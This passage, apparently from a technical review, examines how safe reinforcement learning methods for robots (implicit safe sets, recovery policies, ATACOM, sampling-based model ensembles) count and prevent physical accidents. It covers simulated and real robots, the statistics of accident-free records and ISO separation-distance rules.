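Zhao and colleagues proposed the implicit safe set algorithm, which includes speed in the safety signal and does not assume that the prediction is linear. For a robot moving on a flat surface, they define a safety index

$$\phi=\sigma+d_{\min}^{\,n}-d^{\,n}-k\,\dot d ,$$

where $d$ is the distance to the obstacle, $d_{\min}$ the smallest permitted distance and $\dot d$ the rate at which the distance changes. The designer chooses the positive constants $\sigma$, $n$ and $k$. When the robot approaches the obstacle, $\dot d$ is negative and the index rises, so a fast approach counts as unsafe even at a distance. The layer allows an action if the index will be zero or less after the next step. If the index is already above zero, the action must at least not raise it.

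There must always be such an action, so the designer has to choose the constants carefully. The rule they derived for this needs only the robot's highest speed relative to the obstacle, $v_{\max}$, and its strongest braking, $a_{\max}$. With $n=1$ it reduces to

$$k\ \ge\ \frac{v_{\max}}{a_{\max}} .$$

For a robot that drives at up to 1 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s², $k$ must be at least 0.5 s. At 1 m/s, the robot must then stay at least 0.5 m from the wall, although it could stop within 0.25 m. A larger $k$ makes the robot even more cautious and lowers its reward, so Zhao and colleagues recommend the smallest value that satisfies the rule.

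When the layer rejects an action, it searches outwards from that action in several random directions, doubling the distance each time until it finds a safe action. It then locates the boundary by repeatedly halving the interval between the last unsafe action and the first safe one, and chooses the boundary point closest to the rejected action. If no direction leads to a safe action, it searches the whole range of actions on a grid.

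Each action tested in this search requires a prediction of the next state. Zhao and colleagues call their method model-free because it needs no equations of motion, but it still needs a black box that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. The black box has to be a simulator or a learned model, because a physical robot can't undo one action to try another from the same state.

In the experiments, a simulator made the safety layer's predictions and used 98 percent of the layer's computing time. The robots were simulated too, so the predictions were unusually accurate, as they were for Oh and colleagues' car. Zhao and colleagues hope to replace the simulator with a faster learned model, but they would then have to allow for the model's errors. A learned model also needs data, and collecting it could cause accidents, as the 1,000 random episodes could.

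With the simulator, the protected robots had no violations in any of the tests, including those on a four-legged robot with 12 action components. Their reward was 95 percent, give or take 9 points, of what leading safe learning methods earned. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian did not reach zero violations even with a cost limit of zero. With three search directions instead of ten, the layer needed about 30 percent of the computing time, but the robot's return was 26 percent lower.

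The proof of safety also requires that the robot can produce every combination of acceleration and turning rate within its limits, and that at most one obstacle is critical at a time. The first version assumed that the time between two actions is close to zero. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2024) extended the proof to longer time steps, but still assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result.

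### Learning to stay safe first

A robot can also learn how to avoid accidents before it learns its task. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* presents a method that switches between a safety policy and a goal-seeking policy. The safety policy is trained first, in a simulator, only to return to a safe region and stay there. The goal-seeking policy is trained afterwards. The idea is that balancing is much the same skill everywhere, so a robot that has mastered it can explore new places.

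The experiments used a drone and a cart that balances a pole. Pretraining took 2.5 million steps for the drone and 2 million for the cart, while learning the goals took 1 million and 500,000. Every pretraining episode could start in any state, including one close to a crash. This is easy in a simulator, but nobody could safely put a real drone that close to a crash thousands of times.

During the second phase, the cart made at most 27 mistakes per run and the drone at most 7. Some runs had none. The cart reached about 70 percent of its goals, compared with 98 percent for an unprotected agent, mainly because the safety policy kept it away from goals near the edge. The drone reached almost as many goals as an unprotected one, though its results varied more.

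The paper does not report the mistakes made during pretraining. There were probably many, since pretraining began with 5,000 random steps and random actions lead to mistakes in both environments.

The quality of the pretraining also affected how many mistakes followed. Of the four safety policies trained for the cart, one led to no mistakes in three runs, while the worst led to more than 25. In the version with the best balance between safety and goals reached, every mistake by the cart happened after the safety policy had taken over, so the agent had detected the danger, but too late for the safety policy to prevent the accident. Before a typical failure, the networks that estimate risk gave very different estimates, which suggests that pretraining had rarely covered such states.

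### Counting the falls that came before

In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) did count the earlier accidents. They trained three simulated walking robots with PPO and a recovery policy, which takes over when the robot strays too far from its normal height and posture. The robots were HalfCheetah, which has two legs and moves in a vertical plane; Ant, which has four legs; and Go1, a model of a four-legged robot sold by Unitree. They had trained each recovery policy separately beforehand, from starting positions that included near-falls.

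If the recovery policy is free, the protected robots fell between 21 and 255 times less often than robots trained with ordinary PPO. But the recovery policies had fallen too while they were learning. If $F_0$ is the number of falls with ordinary PPO, $F_1$ the number with the recovery policy, and $P$ the number of falls while training that policy, the reduction is

$$\frac{F_0}{F_1+P/n}$$

when $n$ training runs share the same recovery policy. HalfCheetah fell about 15 times on average with protection and about 3,900 times without it. Adding the 168 earlier falls to a single run lowers the reduction from 255 times to 21 times.

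| Robot | Falls while training the recovery policy | Reduction, earlier falls ignored | Reduction, all charged to one run | Reduction, shared by 40 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 168 | 255 times | 21.3 times | 200 times |
| Ant | 17,723 | 43 times | 2.0 times | 29 times |
| Go1 | 5,469 | 21 times | 2.8 times | 18 times |

For Ant and Go1, most of the benefit disappears if the designer needs the recovery policy only once. Dividing the accidents from training the recovery policy across many runs is reasonable when the same robot will learn many tasks, as long as the policy still works in each of them. The figure of 40 is the number of protected runs in the study. The result for HalfCheetah is less certain than the others because its recovery policy was trained with an older program that ended episodes early under a rule the researchers no longer have.

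Daneshmand and colleagues acknowledge that their approach moves the falls to an earlier phase instead of eliminating them, but they argue that this phase can take place in a simulator or a controlled rig, where falling does little damage. The larger reductions apply if the recovery policy learns in a simulator and also works on the physical robot, and the smaller ones apply if it has to learn on the hardware. Even then, its falls may do less damage in a rig than on open ground.

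Methods that start from a safe policy may also cause accidents while that policy is being trained. *SPoRt* (2025) adapts an existing safe policy to a new task while limiting how far the robot's behaviour may depart from it. In the case studies, the researchers trained the safe policy with ordinary soft actor-critic, which caused several violations during training. In one case study, they also trained a separate policy for the new task without regard to safety, and let the agent continue after it entered a hazard. They suggest that a roboticist could train the safe policy in a simulator or with a safety harness, then check it in the real environment.

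### What each source may cost

A complete count of accidents would include those that happened while someone gathered the safety knowledge and those that happened later because that knowledge was wrong. The table compares five sources on both.

| Source of safety knowledge | Example | Possible accidents while obtaining it | Possible accidents later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics model | the arm of Thumm and Althoff | few, mainly in tests of braking and other limits | the robot or a person exceeds the assumed limits |
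| Simulator | Zhao and colleagues; the pretrained safety policy in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* | simulated ones only, apart from tests to calibrate the simulator | the physical robot behaves differently from the simulated one |
| Logs of earlier operation | the data-centre logs that Dalal and colleagues had in mind | any that happened while someone else was operating the system | the policy proposes actions that the logs don't cover |
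| Random trials | the experiments of Dalal and colleagues | many, unless a backup takes over in time or there is nothing to hit | the fitted model is wrong, for example about momentum |
| Safe first policy | *SPoRt*; CRABS, by Luo and Ma | those that occur while the first policy is learning, or none if an engineer can write it by hand | the robot meets states that the first policy can't handle |

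## Whether zero accidents holds on physical robots

Nearly all the accident counts so far come from simulated robots. A simulator can give the safety layer the robot's exact position and carry out each action exactly as specified. A physical robot has sensors that err, motors that respond late and parts that wear out. It may also share a room with people who do things the designer did not expect. Each of these can invalidate a different step of the proof that the robot stays safe.

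### Where the proof can fail

The layer checks an action against the measured state, so sensor error can lead it to approve an action that is unsafe in the true state. Speed is especially hard to measure because a robot often has to calculate it from two positions. If each position can be off by 1 cm and the measurements are 0.1 s apart, the speed can be off by 0.2 m/s.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* tests this problem in simulation with ATACOM, the method that scales down motion near a limit. A simple hand-written controller steered a robot toward a target among ten obstacles, each moving in a circle at up to half the robot's top speed. When ATACOM had the obstacles' exact speeds, the robot reached the target in time and without a collision in every episode. With speeds calculated from noisy positions, it succeeded in 93 percent of episodes. When ATACOM treated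 the obstacles as stationary, it succeeded in 55 percent.

With a delay, the robot's state can change between the layer's check and the moment the action takes effect. Suppose the robot from the earlier example is 0.30 m from the wall, driving toward it at 1.0 m/s, and needs 0.25 m to stop. If its brakes respond 0.06 s late, it travels another 0.06 m before braking and has only 0.24 m left. It hits the wall at 0.2 m/s, even though the layer calculated the stopping distance correctly. To restore the proof, the designer has to know the longest possible delay and have the layer predict where the robot will be after that delay.

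Imperfect tracking means the robot doesn't exactly follow the motion the layer approved. A layer for an arm may output joint speeds, which another controller must then produce with the motors. In simulated air hockey, researchers gave ATACOM a wrong value for the arm's top joint speed. When the value was 10 to 50 percent too high, the layer output speeds the arm couldn't reach, and violations were generally more frequent than when the value was too low. Too low a value made the arm hit the puck more slowly and score less often. Even with the correct value, the arm violated a limit in 0.1 percent of training episodes, mainly because it corrected its motion only 50 times a second and did not follow commands exactly.

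The theory behind ATACOM allows for some of this. If the model's error in the rate of change of the state is never more than $\omega$, the robot can cross a limit by at most about

$$\frac{\eta_J\,\omega}{\lambda},$$

where $\eta_J$ measures how strongly the safety condition responds to a change in the state, and $\lambda$ is the strength with which the method pulls the robot back. For a robot in front of a wall, $\eta_J$ is 1. With an error of 0.05 m/s and a $\lambda$ of 10 per second, the robot can overstep the limit by 5 mm. The designer can move the limit 5 mm away from the wall to compensate, but has to know $\omega$ to do so.

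A correct model becomes wrong as the robot wears, so an accepted action may no longer lead back into the safe set. If the brakes weaken from 2 to 1.6 m/s² over a year, the layer overestimates how hard the robot can brake, as it did on the wet floor. The designer can assume worn brakes from the first day, which makes the robot slower, or measure the braking distance regularly.

People can move faster than the model allows. They can also leave the robot without a safe action, and the induction requires at least one in every state the robot reaches. In the test with ten circling obstacles, ATACOM's success rate fell to 90 percent when the obstacles could move as fast as the robot, although it still had their exact speeds. Several obstacles sometimes closed in at once, leaving no action that could prevent a collision. The rate was 87 percent when the obstacles could move up to one and a half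 times as fast as the robot.

Liu and colleagues ran ATACOM on a physical TIAGo++ robot that brought a cup of water to a person who was looking at a phone and ignoring the robot. When the person reached for an orange, the robot moved out of the way and kept the cup upright. The method needs to know or estimate the person's velocity, so a sudden movement is a harder test than a slow reach. The robot had learned the task in simulation, as had the humanoid and drone in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* and the humanoid that climbed stairs after training with CBF-RL. These demonstrations show that a trained policy can work on hardware, but the robots were no longer exploring.

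### Google's legged robot

Daneshmand and colleagues describe fine-tuning a walking policy in the real world as common practice. In *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (2020), an early example of learning on hardware, a legged robot learned to walk forward and backward and to turn both ways in a single session. The system chose the walking direction to keep the robot inside its training area, and it needed less than a tenth as many manual resets as an earlier system. A safety constraint made falls much rarer, but the robot still needed a hand-designed controller to stand up after falling.

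In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues at Google (2022) tried to prevent falls by a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot that weighs 12.7 kg. The robot uses a learner policy to improve at the task. When it enters the safety trigger set, a recovery policy takes over to bring it back to a stable stance. This set contains states in which the robot is close to falling but can probably still be saved. For the A1, these are states in which the body is lower than 0.2 m or higher than 0.3 m, tilts by more than about 15 degrees, or moves or rolls sideways too fast.

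The method hands control back to the learner policy once a simplified model of the robot's motion predicts that the robot's states would stay outside the trigger set under that policy. In a simulated walking task, the robots fell 551 times on average without this prediction and 204 times when it covered 20 steps, or about a third of a second. The reward dropped by about 6 percent because the recovery policy was in control more often.

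The physical robot didn't have enough computing power for the prediction, so the recovery policy kept control for one second each time it took over. The recovery policy was a conventional controller tuned in simulation, because that worked better on the hardware than a trained neural network.

The robot practised three tasks. The first was to walk with less energy. The second, catwalk, was to place its left and right feet close together, which makes it less stable. The third was to balance on two diagonally opposite legs.

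| Task | Training time | Falls | Steps controlled by the recovery policy | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient walking | 45 minutes | 0 | from 20% to almost 0% | 34% less energy than its normal trot |
| Catwalk | 29 minutes | 0 | 6.8% in the first round of training | feet 41% closer together |
| Two-leg balance | 28 minutes | 4 | from 82.5% to 67.5% | up to four jumps on two legs |

The paper reports fewer than five falls in the balancing task, and *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022) gives the exact number. These training times add up to 102 minutes, although the paper's abstract gives a total of 115 minutes of hardware time.

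The two tasks without falls are encouraging, but the robot had a lot of help. The learner policy only adjusted how often the robot stepped, how long each foot stayed in the air, how the legs were timed and, in the catwalk task, where the feet landed. A conventional controller then calculated the motor torques 250 times a second. The policies for the first two tasks started from scratch, but the robot could already walk. The policy for the balancing task had already trained in simulation. Even at the end of that task, the recovery policy was in control for about two thirds of the steps.

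Before training, Yang and colleagues also tuned the trigger set on the physical robot by running a random policy and adjusting the set until it prevented falls. A complete count of falls would include any that happened during this tuning, as well as those of the pretrained recovery policies in the previous section.

In the simulated catwalk task, a trigger set with a stricter limit on sideways motion reduced the average number of falls from 335 to 275 but cut the reward by more than half. An older method, Recovery RL, also had no falls in the first round of catwalk training on the physical robot, but its recovery policy controlled 75.6 percent of the steps, so the learner policy got little practice.

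Yang and colleagues didn't prove that the recovery policy can save the robot from every state in the trigger set, and they acknowledge that it sometimes fails. The case for its safety therefore depends on how few times the robot fell.

### An arm that practised air hockey

*Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* reports the longest hardware run described here. A seven-joint KUKA arm had to hit an air-hockey puck into the opposite goal from varying starting positions. ATACOM kept the joints within their ranges, the mallet at the right height and inside the table's edges, and the elbow away from the table. After each shot, a second robot with a vacuum gripper put the puck back, so the arm could practise without a person resetting the table.

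The policy first trained in simulation, where it scored in 87 percent of attempts (*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* gives 86 percent). On the physical arm, it scored in only 12 percent. The arm still hit the puck at a similar speed, but scoring requires a precise direction, and small differences in how the arm and puck moved made most shots miss. A conventional planning method scored in 30 percent of attempts.

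More training in the same simulator would probably not have helped, because the policy had already learned what it could there. Learning the task from scratch on the hardware would have taken more than 100 hours. The researchers instead collected 100 episodes with the transferred policy and used them to correct its estimates of the return. Then they let the policy continue learning on the table. After 500 episodes it was worse than at the start, probably because the estimates were still partly wrong. After 3,000 episodes, or about 24 hours, it scored in 71 percent of attempts.

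The researchers reported less detail about safety than about scoring. They tested the arm for 100 episodes after every 500 episodes of training and measured how far it exceeded its limits. The largest violation in these tests was "close to zero". That is strong evidence against serious collisions in the tests, but it doesn't show how many violations occurred during the 3,000 training episodes, when the arm was exploring. If the simulated violation rate of 0.1 percent also applied to the physical arm, about three of those episodes would have contained a violation. A violation might be a joint going slightly past its permitted range, so it doesn't necessarily involve a collision or damage.

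The result depends on knowing the limits in advance. D-ATACOM, the version that learns them from experience, still needs accidents, because the robot has to enter unsafe states to learn which ones they are. *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes direct training on physical robots as still challenging for this reason.

### A race car with several models of itself

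ATACOM uses one model and a bound on its error. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses several models, all consistent with the data a robot car has collected so far. Before each episode, the algorithm looks for a policy that would be safe under all of them. If one model predicts that the car will grip the floor in a bend and another that it will slide into an obstacle, the algorithm rejects the policy. As the car collects more data, the models become more alike and the algorithm can allow faster driving.

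Let $f^1,\dots,f^M$ be the sampled models and $J_c(\pi,f)$ the expected cost of a policy if $f$ describes the robot correctly. The algorithm chooses a policy that satisfies

$$J_c(\pi,f^m)\le d-\Delta\quad\text{for every } m=1,\dots,M.$$

The limit is $d$, and the margin $\Delta$ allows for the difference between reality and the closest sampled model. The proof requires at least one model to be close to reality. If each sample has a probability $p$ of being close enough, the probability that all of them miss is $(1-p)^M$. To keep this below $\delta$, the algorithm needs

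$$M\ \ge\ \frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-p)}$$

samples. For $p=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, that means 299 models. A designer can make do with fewer by accepting less accurate ones, but then the margin has to be larger and the robot has to be more cautious. The required margin also grows with the square of the episode's length.

The algorithm must also make the robot explore, since a very cautious policy might never reveal anything new. Many methods add a reward for visiting uncertain states. Vignola and colleagues instead require each policy to visit enough of these states, measuring uncertainty by the spread of the model's predictions. When no safe policy meets this requirement, the robot has little left to learn within the safe region, and the algorithm selects the best known safe policy.

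For models called Gaussian processes, which estimate their own uncertainty, the theorem gives

$$\Pr\bigl[J_c(\pi_n,f^*)\le d\ \text{ for every episode } n\bigr]\ \ge\ 1-2\delta,$$

where $f^*$ is the robot's true behaviour. With $\delta=0.05$, there is at least a 90 percent chance that every policy used in training meets the limit. The guarantee covers the whole of training, but it concerns an expected-cost constraint, so single episodes may still exceed the limit. The proof also assumes that the designer knows how wrong the initial model can be and that at least one policy is safe under all the models that this allows.

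Vignola and colleagues tested the method on a small remote-controlled race car, which had to drive around some tyres to reach a target. The controller sent 60 commands a second, and both the car and the motion-capture system responded with a delay. To compensate, the researchers gave the policy a series of past measurements and commands, 45 numbers in all.

Gaussian processes become too slow with so much data, so the car used five neural networks. The safety theorem doesn't apply to this version. Under the rule above, five samples would be enough for $\delta=0.05$ only if each had at least a 45 percent chance of being close to reality, and the networks aren't guaranteed to meet that condition.

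The researchers first collected 25,000 steps, about seven minutes of driving at 60 steps a second, with a safe but slow policy. The car then learned for 75 episodes in each of three runs. It improved on its starting policy and stayed within the cost limit. A version that used only the average of the five cost estimates had higher costs during training, which suggests that checking each model separately made the car safer.

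The safety limit applied to the kinetic energy lost in collisions with the tyres, and was deliberately set high enough to allow light contact. The car stayed within this limit throughout, but the experiment didn't test whether it could learn without touching anything.

### What a record of zero proves

Suppose that a physical arm completes 6,000 episodes without an accident, as many as in one of Thumm and Althoff's simulated training runs. If the accident probability is $p$ in every episode and the episodes are independent, the probability of such a record is $(1-p)^{6000}$. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

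$$(1-p)^{n}=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If a robot arm completes n episodes without an accident, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its accident rate is about 3/n per episode. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 6,000 accident-free episodes, the bound is 0.05 percent per episode. A hundred such arms that each complete 100 episodes a day could therefore still average five accidents a day between them.

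The same rule applies to operating time if accidents occur at a constant rate. Google's robot walked for 45 minutes without a fall in the efficient-walking task, so the upper bound on its fall rate is three per 45 minutes, or four per hour. The robot may well have been much safer than that, but 45 minutes is too short to show it.

Even these bounds are too optimistic for a robot that is learning. Each episode changes the policy, so one episode affects the risk in the next. A lucky pass close to an obstacle may teach the robot to drive closer next time. Episodes also share the same floor, sensor calibration and battery, so one fault can affect many of them.

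The accident probability also changes from policy to policy. Suppose the first 5,999 policies carry no risk and the last update produces one that crashes half the time. The robot still has a 50% chance of finishing all 6,000 episodes without an accident. At best, an accident-free record puts an upper bound on the average risk of the policies the robot has already used. To measure the risk of the final policy, researchers have to stop the training and test that policy in new episodes.

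A proof avoids this problem because it covers every policy the layer could receive, including ones the robot hasn't learned yet. More episodes don't strengthen it, and a long record without accidents can't replace it. But it doesn't show how often its assumptions fail.

Researchers can therefore learn more by testing the assumptions directly. A braking test measures how much of the permitted distance the robot needs, which cannot be inferred from the absence of an accident. If the robot never uses more than 60 percent of that distance in 300 stops, the assumption has a comfortable margin. If it often uses 99 percent, it is likely to exceed the limit eventually, even though it passed every test. The tests still have to include worn brakes, wet floors and heavy loads if the robot will encounter them at work.

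### What counts as an accident

A record of zero accidents also depends on what the researchers count as an accident. Their definitions differ even more than the tasks of the robots in the table. The arm beside the person was simulated, and the other three robots were physical.

| Robot | What counts against it | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Thumm and Althoff's arm beside a person | contact while the arm is moving | a person touching the stopped arm |
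| Google's legged robot | a fall | a stumble that the recovery policy corrects |
| Air-hockey arm | exceeding a limit on its joints or position | a missed shot |
| Race car | an expected collision energy above the limit | light contact with the tyres |

The definition for the arm beside a person resembles speed and separation monitoring, a rule for industrial robots that requires a moving robot to stay far enough from a person to stop before they touch. Once the robot has stopped, the person may touch it. The rule is part of the international standard ISO 10218, whose current edition, from 2025, includes guidance that ISO first published separately in 2016.

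The required distance can be written as

$$S = v_h\,(T_r+T_s)+v_r\,T_r+B+C+Z .$$

Here $v_h$ is the person's speed and $v_r$ is the robot's speed towards the person. The robot takes time $T_r$ to react and then time $T_s$ to stop, and $B$ is the distance it travels while braking. The term $C$ allows for a hand that reaches past the sensor before the sensor detects the person, and $Z$ covers errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

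Suppose the person walks at 1.6 m/s and the robot moves at 0.5 m/s, reacts after 0.1 s and stops 0.3 s later. During these 0.4 s the person covers 0.64 m. The robot moves 0.05 m before it reacts and about 0.08 m while braking. With another 0.10 m for $C$ and $Z$ together, the robot has to start stopping when the person is about 0.87 m away. If its reaction time doubles to 0.2 s, the distance grows to about 1.08 m.

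Under this rule, Thumm and Althoff's arm had no accidents in training, even though the person touched it in about 10 percent of episodes. If every contact counted as an accident, there would have been about 600 in 6,000 episodes. Neither count is enough to judge the harm, because walking into a stopped arm is usually much less dangerous than being struck by a moving one, but a sharp tool at the end of the arm can injure someone either way. Another ISO rule, power and force limiting, allows a moving robot to touch a person repeatedly if the force and pressure stay below set limits.
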